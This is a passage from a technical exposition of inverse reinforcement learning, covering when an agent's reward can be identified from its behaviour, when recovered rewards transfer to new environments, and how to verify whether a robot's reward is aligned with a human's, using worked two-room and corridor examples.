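Half of the proof rearranges the formula for the policy to show that any reward f that produces π must have the form given in the theorem. Taking logarithms gives λ·log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]. Solving for f gives the theorem's formula with V in place of v.

The other half of the proof must show that every choice of v works. Suppose that the values for the reward f are v. Then exp(Q(s,a)/λ) equals π(a|s)·exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so summing over actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), and v satisfies the equation that defines the soft-optimal values. The proof must also rule out any other solution. Let g be the difference between the true values and v, divided by λ. Cao and colleagues show that g in any state is at least γ times a weighted average of g over the possible next states. That average cannot be below the minimum of g, so the minimum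 is at least γ times itself. Because γ is less than 1, the minimum cannot be negative. A similar argument shows that the maximum cannot be positive, so g is 0 everywhere and the true values are v.

Three choices of v for the two-room agent give these rewards, all with exactly the same soft-optimal policy:

| v(Left), v(Right) | Left, stay | Left, move | Right, stay | Right, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
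| 1.29, 2.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.29, 1.10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | −0.64 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −1.46 |

The first row is the training reward and the second is the shaped reward from before. Replacing one v with another adds exactly a potential-shaping term, whose potential is the old v minus the new one, so soft-optimal behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping.

Counting free numbers gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n·k entries. The policy's probabilities in each state add up to 1, so it supplies only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n unknown, one per state. The policy supplies two of the four numbers in the two-room example, and would supply 900 of 1,000 with 100 states and 10 actions. One of the missing numbers doesn't matter, because adding a constant to v only adds a constant to every reward. Observing the agent under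 another discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment can supply the others.

If the agent can get from any state to any other, the observer can estimate both the policy and the dynamics from the frequencies in one long run, because the agent will try every action in every state repeatedly. But the theorem assumes that the observer knows λ. Someone who assumed λ = 1 for the two-room agent would recover rewards 1.7 times too large, up to shaping, because multiplying the rewards and λ by the same factor leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

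### The reading on which only the present counts

With v = 0, the formula becomes f(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s), so each action's reward is λ times the log of the probability that the agent takes it. Every state has a value of 0, so the agent gains nothing by reaching one state rather than another, and it chooses as if only the present step mattered. On this reading, the agent moves out of Left because moving has a reward of −0.24 and staying has a reward of −0.64, not because Right is a better state to be in.

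Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly interpret agents this way, because they model an action's probability as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) call such rewards myopic and prove that fitting one to demonstrations is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, so the reward only restates the policy.

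Since we can always choose v = 0, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward. This implied reward exists whether an agent plans ahead or runs on fixed habits, as it did for the bottle cap in the first section. The theorem therefore can't test whether an agent has a goal, because it only shows what follows if the agent is soft-optimal.

### Why imperfect choices can reveal more

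Perfectly optimal agents behave identically under the training reward and under the penalty for ending up in Left. Soft-optimal agents with λ = 0.587 do not:

| Reward | Moves out of Left | Stays in Right |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 67% | 92% |
| Penalty for ending a step in Left | 85% | 85% |

With the penalty, the agent faces the same choice in both rooms, where ending up in Left loses 1 and ending up in Right loses nothing, so it makes mistakes equally often in each. With the training reward, a mistake loses more in Right than in Left, so the agent makes fewer mistakes in Right. In general, λ times the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the gap between their Q-values, whereas an optimal agent's behaviour reveals only which Q-value is larger.

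Noise also lets us rule out a constant reward when a soft-optimal agent takes some actions more often than others, because a constant reward would make it take every action equally often. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the familiar constant-reward example has given the false impression that rewards are never identifiable.

Mistakes also take the agent to more places. An optimal agent that starts in Right never leaves, so its behaviour doesn't show what it would do in Left. That behaviour would be consistent with a reward of 100 for staying in Left, provided that leaving Right carried a penalty of more than 98. The soft-optimal agent leaves Right once in twelve steps, and its choices in Left would soon reveal a reward of that size.

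A soft-optimal agent's errors reveal the sizes of the rewards because the agent makes an error less often when the error would lose it more reward. If it instead erred in a fixed 10% of its choices, regardless of how much reward was at stake, its error rate would carry no information about those sizes.

### How other kinds of data compare

Skalse and colleagues place these results in a common framework. For each kind of data, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, no matter how much of it was collected. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which allows a further change they call S′-redistribution. It raises the reward for arriving in one possible next state and lowers it for another, so that the action's expected reward stays the same. This change isn't possible when the reward depends only on the current state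 and action.

The data may also come from a judge who compares trajectories, the sequences of states an agent passes through and actions it takes. If two trajectories have returns G₁ and G₂, a noisy judge prefers the second with probability exp(β·G₂)/(exp(β·G₁) + exp(β·G₂)), where β measures how reliable the judge is. A perfect judge always prefers the trajectory with the higher return.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
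|---|---|
| Q-values, either optimal, soft-optimal or for a known policy | S′-redistribution |
| Soft-optimal policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Set of all optimal policies | any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | changes to impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; changes to unreachable steps |
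| Perfect comparisons of fragments | changes to impossible steps; positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and zeros at zero |
| Perfect comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | as for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus positive scaling |

If one kind of data can be computed from another, it can't reveal more about the reward than the other does. For example, a soft-optimal policy can be computed from the soft-optimal Q-values, and it reveals less than they do. Shaping the reward shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged because the policy depends only on the differences between them.

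In the row for optimal policies, an observer who sees only one such policy must assume that it takes every optimal action some of the time. Otherwise the actions it never takes might be equally good, and the all-zero reward would fit again. According to Skalse and colleagues, little harm results if this assumption is wrong. Some optimal actions are then inferior under the inferred reward, but no suboptimal action becomes optimal, so the reward still passes the inclusion test OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R).

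Noisy comparisons of fragments are the most informative data in the table, because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the judge prefers the step with probability P, the step's reward is log(P/(1 − P))/β. At β = 1, a preference rate of 73% means a reward of 1. A perfect judge would prefer this step every time, which would reveal only that the step's reward is positive.

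Knowing only the order of the rewards is not always enough to act well. Suppose an agent makes one choice, between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing, and earns nothing afterwards. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 1.5 instead of 3, the gamble would be worth only 0.75 and the agent should take the sure reward, but a perfect judge would still rank the outcomes in the same order. A noisy judge's choices would distinguish the two cases, because with β = 1 the judge would choose 3 over 1 in 88% of comparisons and 1.5 over 1 in 62%. A perfect judge's choices would also distinguish them if the judge compared lotteries instead of outcomes.

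Perfect comparisons of fragments are the only data in the table that can fall short in this way. The others are enough for the agent to behave optimally in every situation it can reach, as long as it stays in the environment that produced the data. Not knowing the potentials does not prevent this.

### Deadlines and continuous environments

With a deadline, soft-optimal behaviour can reveal the numbers it otherwise leaves undetermined. Suppose the agent has a known number of steps, rewards after the last step don't count, and the reward function stays the same throughout. On the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards. One step earlier, they also depend on the value of each state with one step left.

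In Left, the two-room agent moves half the time on its last step, because both actions earn 0. With two steps to go, it moves 64% of the time. From this shift, an observer can calculate that Right is worth 0.69 more than Left when one step remains. Together with the choices on the last step, this shows that staying in Right earns exactly 1 more than each of the other actions, which determines the reward up to a constant.

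Kim and colleagues proved a result of this kind for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. Both results require an environment with enough variety. A deterministic environment has enough if the agent can stay in its starting state and can eventually reach every other state. The result fails if the states form two groups and every action moves the agent from one group to the other, because adding 1 to all rewards in one group and subtracting 1/γ from all rewards in the other does not change the agent's choices.

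Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theory from finite tables to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the positions and forces of a robot arm. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps T and bounded rewards, which may differ from step to step. Adding an amount hₜ(s,a) to the reward at each step t leaves the soft-optimal behaviour unchanged exactly when, for some bounded functions ψₜ of the state,

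```
hₜ(s,a) = ψₜ(s) − E[ ψₜ₊₁(s′) ],   with ψ = 0 after the last step
```

except in situations that the agent meets with probability zero. This is potential shaping again, without a discount and with the sign reversed, and the proof compares logarithms of probabilities much as in the finite case. The deadline does not determine the potentials here, because they may change from step to step along with the rewards.

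The exception for situations of probability zero matters more in continuous spaces. If a soft-optimal agent has zero probability of landing on a particular point, a reward of a million for stopping there would not affect its behaviour. The exceptions do not depend on the reward, because all soft-optimal policies in a given environment assign probability zero to the same situations.

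## When does a recovered reward carry over to a new environment?

If an observer recovers an agent's reward up to potential shaping, that reward explains the agent's behaviour perfectly while the environment stays the same, but may not explain it after the environment changes. In this section, "goal" means the implied reward, and the observed agent is soft-optimal unless stated otherwise.

The shaped two-room reward pays 0.5 for moving out of Left or staying in Right, and nothing for staying in Left. Now suppose someone rewires Left so that its two actions swap effects: "stay" takes the agent to Right, and "move" leaves it where it is. Under the training reward the best plan is still to reach Right, which is worth 0.5·2 = 1. An agent that optimises the shaped reward sees different options:

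```
"move" in Left for ever:           0.5 + 0.5·0.5 + 0.25·0.5 + … = 1
"stay" once, then stay in Right:   0 + 0.5·1                     = 0.5
```

It repeats "move" in Left for ever and earns a true return of 0 where 1 was available.

The 0.5 for moving out of Left was early credit for the value of Right. Because the reward is a function of state and action, it gives that credit for the action even if the agent doesn't reach Right. A reward defined on full transitions would give 0.5 for going from Left to Right and 0 for staying in Left, whichever action the agent used. The potentials would then cancel along every path in the rewired environment too, and the agent would go to Right.

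However, the data also fit rewards that do not have that form. Before the rewiring, "move" never led from Left back to Left, so a reward of 100 for that transition would have fitted the behaviour just as well.

### How arbitrary can the learned reward be?

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem also affects transitions that do occur in training. Take a true reward R₁, any old and new dynamics, and any target numbers L(s,a). Then there is a reward R₂ with

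```
E_old[ R₂(s,a,s′) ] = E_old[ R₁(s,a,s′) ]   for every state and action
E_new[ R₂(s,a,s′) ] = L(s,a)                wherever the old and new dynamics differ
```

R₂ is therefore an S′-redistribution of R₁ in training and produces the same behaviour there. In the new environment, R₂'s expected rewards can take any value for the actions whose effects have changed.

For example, suppose the door out of Left opens on 90% of attempts in training and on 80% in the new environment, and the true reward for trying it is 0. A learned reward of −10 for getting through and 90 for failing averages 0.9·(−10) + 0.1·90 = 0 in training. In the new environment it averages 0.8·(−10) + 0.2·90 = 10, so the agent would keep trying the door to collect the reward for failing. A learned reward like this exists whenever the two probability distributions differ, but the closer they are, the larger the rewards must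 be. If the door opened on 89% of attempts in the new environment, the same effect would require rewards of −100 and 900. Limiting the size of rewards would therefore limit the damage, but the theorem assumes no such limit.

The theorem requires that the reward can depend on the next state. Even when it can't, behaviour doesn't distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping, and that ambiguity was enough to cause the failure in the rewired room. The theorem also doesn't cover noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, which leave only the rewards of newly possible transitions undetermined.

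### Watching the same agent in two environments

In a single environment, a soft-optimal policy leaves one unknown number per state. A second environment supplies a second set of equations for the same reward, and Cao and colleagues show when the two sets together are enough. Suppose the environments have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and E₁ and E₂ average over their next states. A change to the reward goes unnoticed in both only if it is a shaping term in both, which means that some functions w and w̃ satisfy

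```
w(s) − γ₁·E₁[ w(s′) ] = w̃(s) − γ₂·E₂[ w̃(s′) ]   for every state and action
```

Constant functions always solve this. If they are the only solutions, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, which is harmless in any environment of this kind.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a check that a computer can run. They arrange the coefficients in a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each unknown. With n states there are 2n unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix (its number of independent columns) is 2n − 1. For the original two rooms and the rewired version, both with γ = 0.5, the equations are

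```
Left,  stay:   0.5·w(Left)                = w̃(Left) − 0.5·w̃(Right)
Left,  move:   w(Left) − 0.5·w(Right)     = 0.5·w̃(Left)
Right, stay:   0.5·w(Right)               = 0.5·w̃(Right)
Right, move:   w(Right) − 0.5·w(Left)     = w̃(Right) − 0.5·w̃(Left)
```

The third line makes w̃(Right) equal to w(Right), and the fourth then makes w̃(Left) equal to w(Left). Substituting these into the first line gives w(Left) = w(Right). Only one of the four numbers is still free, so the rank is 3, which is 2·2 − 1. An observer who watched the agent both before and after the rewiring could therefore rule out the shaped reward.

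Changing the discount factor can work as well, even if the dynamics stay the same. The condition then fails only if some quantity varies between states but has the same expected next value whatever the agent does. The two-room example meets the condition because staying and moving always lead to different rooms.

If an agent cannot influence the weather, a bonus for rainy days does not affect what it does. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of agents in any number of such environments cannot reveal the bonus. The bonus matters only if the agent can later influence the weather, so they give a weaker condition for transfer: every reward that fits the observed environments works in a new one exactly when observing the agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

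Their experiments show that a recovered reward can transfer even when it is not identifiable. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, with 400 states and productivity shocks that the firm does not control, the matrix has rank 552, but identification requires 799. The recovered reward still predicts the firm's behaviour when the spread of the shocks rises from 0.02 and 0.04 in the observed environments to 0.6 in the new one. In a windy grid, also with 400 states, observing agents under four wind distributions is enough for the reward to transfer to any other wind distribution, although it remains unidentifiable.

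### Simpler rewards and chosen experiments

One environment can be enough if the reward is known not to depend on the action. Rolland and colleagues note that the condition is the same as for two discount factors, so the two-room example meets it too. Behaviour can also contradict this assumption about the reward. If rewards depended only on the room, the soft-optimal agent would favour the better room equally strongly from either room. It makes fewer mistakes in Right than in Left, so no such reward fits its behaviour.

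Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that rewards depend only on the state, but their agent is perfectly optimal and the observer designs the environments. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity covers the reward's units and zero point, along with the constant reward, which no behaviour can rule out. Experimental ambiguity is the remainder, which persists because the agent has not faced a choice that would resolve it. If the observer can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, a logarithmic number of experiments removes the experimental ambiguity.

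So few can be enough because the observer can use binary search. The observer scales the rewards so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, then has the agent choose between a state of unknown reward and a lottery that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. Everything afterwards is the same whichever the agent chooses, so it prefers the unknown state if that state's reward is above p. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices locate the reward to within about a thousandth. If the observer can only choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative one at each step is within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy.

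### How different must the environments be?

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly, so with finite data it can hold and still be useless. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, in which the true reward is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Actions have no effect in one training environment, and in the other a single action changes the probabilities of the next state by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But when β is tiny, the agent acts almost at random in both environments, and the opposite of the true reward explains its behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the choice of action matters more, an agent that optimises this opposite reward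 has a regret of about 4.81, when the total reward cannot exceed 10.

To measure how different two environments are, they compare the shaping terms each one allows. These form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. Any two such subspaces share the constant rewards. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle between them once the constants are set aside, and the rank condition says only that θ₂ is not zero. If the learned reward makes the observed behaviour optimal to within ε̂ in both training environments, then in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor

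```
regret ≤ ε̂ / ( η·σ·sin²(θ₂/2) )
```

where η and σ are constants that depend on the bonus for randomness, the range of possible rewards and the environment.

For the two rooms and their rewired version, θ₂ is 37° and sin²(θ₂/2) is 0.1. If the only change in the second environment were that the door out of Left opens 90% of the time, θ₂ would be 1.4°. Both pairs pass the rank test, but the guarantee for the second pair is about 630 times weaker because of the angle factor.

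The other constants are a bigger obstacle. With the usual entropy bonus, they grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) and with the size of the rewards relative to the bonus. For the original and rewired rooms, with rewards between 0 and 1, an equal chance of starting in either room and λ = 0.587, the explicit bound multiplies ε̂ by about 130 million. The paper's algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε̂², so no realistic data set would be large enough to meet the guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case bounds and may be far from tight. They tested transfer on a windy grid, with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each of two experts. As the theorem predicts, transfer improved when stronger winds made the two environments more different.

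A reward learned in a single environment is also guaranteed to carry over, but only to environments with similar dynamics. The requirement is reversed in this case, because the largest angle between the old and new environments must be small enough that a shaping term in one is nearly a shaping term in the other.

### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to change, an observer can choose the most informative dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this with a finite set of available dynamics, a reward that is linear in known features, and a soft-optimal expert whose level of randomness the observer knows. Their method first cycles through all the dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics under which the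 expert's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst regret across the available dynamics is at most proportional to d⋆·d_U/(n·m), up to logarithmic factors. d_U is the number of independent directions in which the available dynamics can reveal the reward, and d⋆ is a related measure that allows for noise. The number of available dynamics affects only the length of the first phase. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations rather than to its square root, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred. For dynamics outside the set, the bound has an extra term, which more demonstrations cannot reduce, for parts of the reward that matter there but that none of the available dynamics reveal.

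Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten dynamics or from just one of the ten. The table gives the worst regret over 1,000 new dynamics, for training sets whose dynamics all differ by similar amounts and for sets in which some dynamics are much more distinctive than others.

| Method | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
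|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

When the environments differ evenly from one another, taking turns among them works almost as well as choosing which to use. A reward learned in a single environment did worse than a copied policy, although the usual argument for learning rewards is that they transfer better. The version without the first phase gave the best results, but the theorem does not cover that version.

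The advantage was larger on 100 random mazes, where active choice without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. This method often picked mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. In such a maze the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

### Transfer to a known target

Sometimes the observer can watch the expert in only one environment but already has data on how the new one works. For this case, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) resolves the ambiguity by assuming a value for the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. If that assumption is wrong, the recovered reward may not carry over. In the two rooms, assuming that "move" always earns 0 recovers the training reward exactly. Assuming instead that "stay"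 always earns 0 gives a reward of 1 for moving out of Left and −2 for moving out of Right, and an agent with this reward would again be stuck in Left after the rewiring.

Even when the assumption is correct, transfer depends on how estimation errors spread. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward first and then plan in the new environment as if the estimate were exact. Hao and colleagues compare this with a coupled method that solves for the reward and the new Q-values together. To a first approximation, the coupled method cancels the effect of any misfit left from the reward-learning step, but not the effect of errors in the estimated dynamics. Their guarantees assume that the data cover the situations that matter and that the candidate functions include the correct ones. Even then, the bound on regret shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data.

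They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 episodes from the target environment. At the lowest level of randomness they tried, coupling cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the agent's decisions hardly improved, with regret falling only from 0.171 to 0.168.

### When the environment is another player

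In a game, each player is part of the other's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader, such as a ranger, commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower, such as a poacher, responds to it. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward so it can choose a better policy.

Watching the follower respond to one fixed policy may never reveal how it would respond to another. Suppose the ranger patrols the east side of a park half the time. One poacher gains 4 by hunting there when it is unguarded and loses 4 when it is guarded, while another gets 0 either way. Both average 0 from hunting in the east, so they behave identically, but only the first would stay away if the ranger patrolled the east every day. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this problem arises for every fixed policy of the leader. No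 algorithm can then guarantee, with probability above one half, a regret below a certain positive constant, however many responses it observes.

A leader who varies the policy can do better. The proposed algorithm assumes the follower's reward is linear in d known features and chooses policies that draw out informative responses. Its expected regret shrinks in proportion to √(d/K) after K observations, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the regret takes about four times as many observations. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because on hard games the regret is at least √(d/K)/44 times the leader's largest reward when d ≥ 32 and K ≥ 4d. The rate is slower than in the single-agent result of Villin and colleagues because the leader's regret can grow in proportion to the error in the estimated reward, while a soft-optimal planner's regret grows with the square of the error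 when the error is small.

The guarantee also requires an initial phase whose length grows exponentially with the size of the follower's reward relative to its randomness. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that could observe the follower at a known equilibrium. The theory covers games with a single simultaneous outcome per round, and Bergerault and colleagues leave games that move through a sequence of states as an open problem.

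## What does a reward that is linear in known features make provable?

Several of the transfer results assumed a reward that is linear in known features. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a state, such as whether a car has just hit another car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

```
R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + w₂·φ₂(s) + … + w_k·φ_k(s)
```

The observer knows the features φ but not the k weights w, so the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the number of states. This makes the reward easier to identify, and Rolland and colleagues give a version of their rank test for this case. The linear form also allows guarantees that don't require identifying the reward. One kind applies to an agent that imitates an expert, and doesn't establish what reward the agent has, if any. Another applies to an agent that plans with its own reward R′, which a tester can ask about.

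### Matching an expert without finding the weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a short calculation. Because the weights are constant, they can be moved outside the expected value:

```
value of π = E[ Σ γᵗ·R(s_t) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ·w·φ(s_t) ] = w·E[ Σ γᵗ·φ(s_t) ] = w·μ(π)
```

The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature under the policy π. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights.

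The two rooms fit this form if each room has one feature, equal to 1 in that room and 0 in the other, and the weights are 0 for Left and 1 for Right. The agent now earns 1 for every step it begins in Right, even if it leaves on that step, but the optimal policy and its values are the same as before. An agent that starts in Left and acts optimally spends one step there and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 discounted step in Right, so its feature expectations are (1, 1). If it starts in Right, they are (0, 2).

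If an agent's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, then

```
|value of agent − value of expert| = |w·(μ_agent − μ_expert)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ_agent − μ_expert‖ ≤ ε
```

for every w whose entries have absolute values that add up to at most 1. The agent therefore does nearly as well as the expert on the true reward without anyone knowing which reward that is.

Suppose an optimal expert and an agent that takes the right action nine times in ten are each equally likely to start in either room. The expert has feature expectations of (0.5, 1.5), and the agent has (0.6, 1.4). The distance between them is 0.14, so the agent can't fall short of the expert by more than 0.14 under any permitted weights. Under the true weights it falls short by 0.1.

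The guarantee is relative to the expert, who need not be optimal, and it doesn't require the agent to behave like the expert. If an expert starts in Right and changes rooms at every step, its feature expectations are (0.67, 1.33). An agent could match them exactly by choosing at random once, at the start, to stay in Right for ever with probability 1/3 or otherwise to move to Left and stay there. The two would earn the same reward on average under every possible weighting of the rooms.

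Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can produce mixtures like this one. It begins with an arbitrary policy and then repeats two steps:

1. Find the weights, within a fixed length, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
2. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The algorithm uses the reward weights it finds only to generate new policies, and it may never recover the true weights.

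The number of demonstrations that suffices, with probability 1 − δ, is

```
m ≥ 2k / (ε·(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)
```

Here ε·(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a share of the largest possible return. For a loss of 5% and δ = 0.05, the two features of the two rooms require about 7,000 demonstrations.

This bound is pessimistic in practice. In a 128 × 128 grid with one feature for each of 64 regions, the same formula gives about 400,000 demonstrations, but Abbeel and Ng's algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few. They also demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each. For a driver trying to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy. The match was looser for time spent in the middle lane, which was 47% for the demonstrator and 32% for the learned policy.

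### Which rewards are aligned?

Feature matching can produce a good policy without identifying a goal. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues ask whether a robot that already has a reward R′(s) = w′·φ(s) will perform well under a human's reward R(s) = w·φ(s). They assume the robot plans perfectly and uses the same features as the human.

Let Φ(s,a) be the feature expectations of taking action a in state s and then following the human's optimal policy. If a* is the human's best action in s and b is any other, then w′ is consistent with the human's policy when

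```
w′·( Φ(s,a*) − Φ(s,b) ) ≥ 0   for every state s and every other action b
```

Each inequality is a half-space constraint, which means the weights must lie on one side of a plane through the origin. The rewards that satisfy every inequality form the consistent reward set, which still includes the all-zero reward.

The smaller aligned reward set contains only rewards that pass the inclusion test OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R). If the human's best action is never tied with another, replacing ≥ with > gives exactly this set. Under any reward in the set, departing from the human's policy lowers the return, so only that policy is optimal.

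In the two rooms, the calculation goes as follows:

| State | Φ of best action | Φ of other action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | move: (1, 1) | stay: (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Right | stay: (0, 2) | move: (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

Both constraints reduce to w′(Right) > w′(Left), so a tester can determine whether the robot is aligned by asking whether it strictly prefers staying in Right to staying in Left.

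A slightly larger example comes from Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. An agent in a corridor of five cells must move left or right at every step, turning back at the ends. The cells have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between cells 4 and 5. With one feature per cell and γ = 0.5, the constraints are

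```
Cell 4:  w′₅ − w′₃ > 0
Cell 3:  (w′₄ − w′₂) + 0.5·(w′₅ − w′₃) > 0
Cell 2:  (w′₃ − w′₁) + 0.5·(w′₄ − w′₂) + 0.25·(w′₅ − w′₃) > 0
```

A robot with weights (−1, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 1) passes all three, even though it values cell 2 above cell 4 and the human prefers cell 4. The disagreement doesn't matter in this corridor, because both would choose to walk to cell 5.

### What the tester has to ask

Brown and colleagues' first theorem lists four kinds of question that allow exact verification:

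| The robot reports | What the tester does | Answers needed in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| its weights w′ | checks the constraints directly | 1 list of 5 weights |
| its reward in chosen states | solves for w′ | 5 |
| its optimal values | works back to the rewards with the Bellman equation, then solves for w′ | 5 |
| preferences between trajectories | asks one question per constraint that the others do not imply | 3 |

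For cell 4, the preference question compares visiting cells 5, 4, 5, 4 and so on with 3, 4, 5, 4 and so on. The two sequences differ only in their first cell, so strictly preferring the one that starts with 5 means w′₅ > w′₃.

A test that asks only for the robot's actions can't verify exact alignment. Suppose the robot's weights are (−1, −0.5, 1, 0.5, 1). In cell 4 it is indifferent between left and right, so it may answer "right" during the test but later go left and alternate between cells 3 and 4, which has a regret of 0.67 from cell 4. A robot whose weights are all zero can also give the correct answer everywhere. If it breaks ties at random, it passes a test of all three choices one time in eight, but if its tie-breaking rule favours moving right, it passes every time.

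Skipping states causes further errors. A robot with weights (3, 0, 0, 0.5, 1) correctly goes right from cell 4, because cell 1 is too far away. But from cell 3 it goes left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2 forever. A short action test therefore needs informative states. Brown and colleagues study a heuristic that selects critical states, where the human's best action is much better than the average action.

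*Value Alignment Verification* evaluated exact and heuristic tests in a wide range of gridworlds, using a simulated tester whose reward was explicit. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the gridworld pipeline from scratch for *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, and added more actions and a reward that was not linear in the features. They report that the tests were highly accurate with few questions, and rarely passed misaligned robots or failed aligned ones. The added cases are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover non-linear rewards.

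Brown and colleagues also studied a driving simulator with continuous states and a human whose values are implicit, meaning that the person may know which of two drives is better without being able to write down a reward function. The test therefore has to be built from the person's preferences, and any mistakes in those preferences carry over to the constraints. In the two-room example, a single wrong answer would reverse the test, so that every aligned robot fails and only misaligned ones pass. If the human erred 10% of the time, independently each time, taking the majority of three answers would reduce the risk of a reversed test to 2.8%.

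### Two environments can stand in for many

The robot that prefers cell 2 to cell 4 passes the corridor test but would fail in an environment where it had to choose between those cells. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can construct environments needs only two test environments to verify approximate alignment across a family of environments, even an infinite one.

The idea builds on the lotteries of Amin and Singh. They also show that two non-constant rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they are equal after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A tester already knows what the reward should be, so it only has to check an upper and a lower bound on it.

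The human's rescaled rewards in the corridor are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In both test environments, the robot starts in one of the middle cells and may stay there for ever or take a lottery that leads permanently to cell 5 or cell 1. For a tolerance of 0.05, the chance of reaching cell 5 is set as follows:

| Starting cell | First environment | Second environment | An aligned robot |
|---|---|---|---|
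| 2 | 20% | 30% | stays, then gambles |
| 3 | 45% | 55% | stays, then gambles |
| 4 | 70% | 80% | stays, then gambles |

Staying in cell 4 in the first environment shows that the cell's rescaled reward is at least 0.7, and gambling in the second shows that it is at most 0.8. The robot with weights (−1, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 1) has a rescaled reward of 0.6 for cell 4, so it gambles in the first environment and fails.

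If a robot passes, its rescaled reward is within 0.05 of the human's in every cell. In any environment with the same cells and discount factor, its regret is therefore at most 2·0.05/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ = 0.5.

Because the test uses only actions, it can't rule out a constant reward. The tester has to either assume the robot's reward is not constant or also ask about strict preferences.

The tester must also be able to adjust every transition without changing any state's features, know the human's reward in each state, and see the robot's choice there. The robot must understand the new dynamics and plan perfectly for them. This is feasible in a simulator with a list of states, but with a real car the tester would have to offer a gamble between an ideal drive and the worst possible crash.

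### Honest answers and good planning

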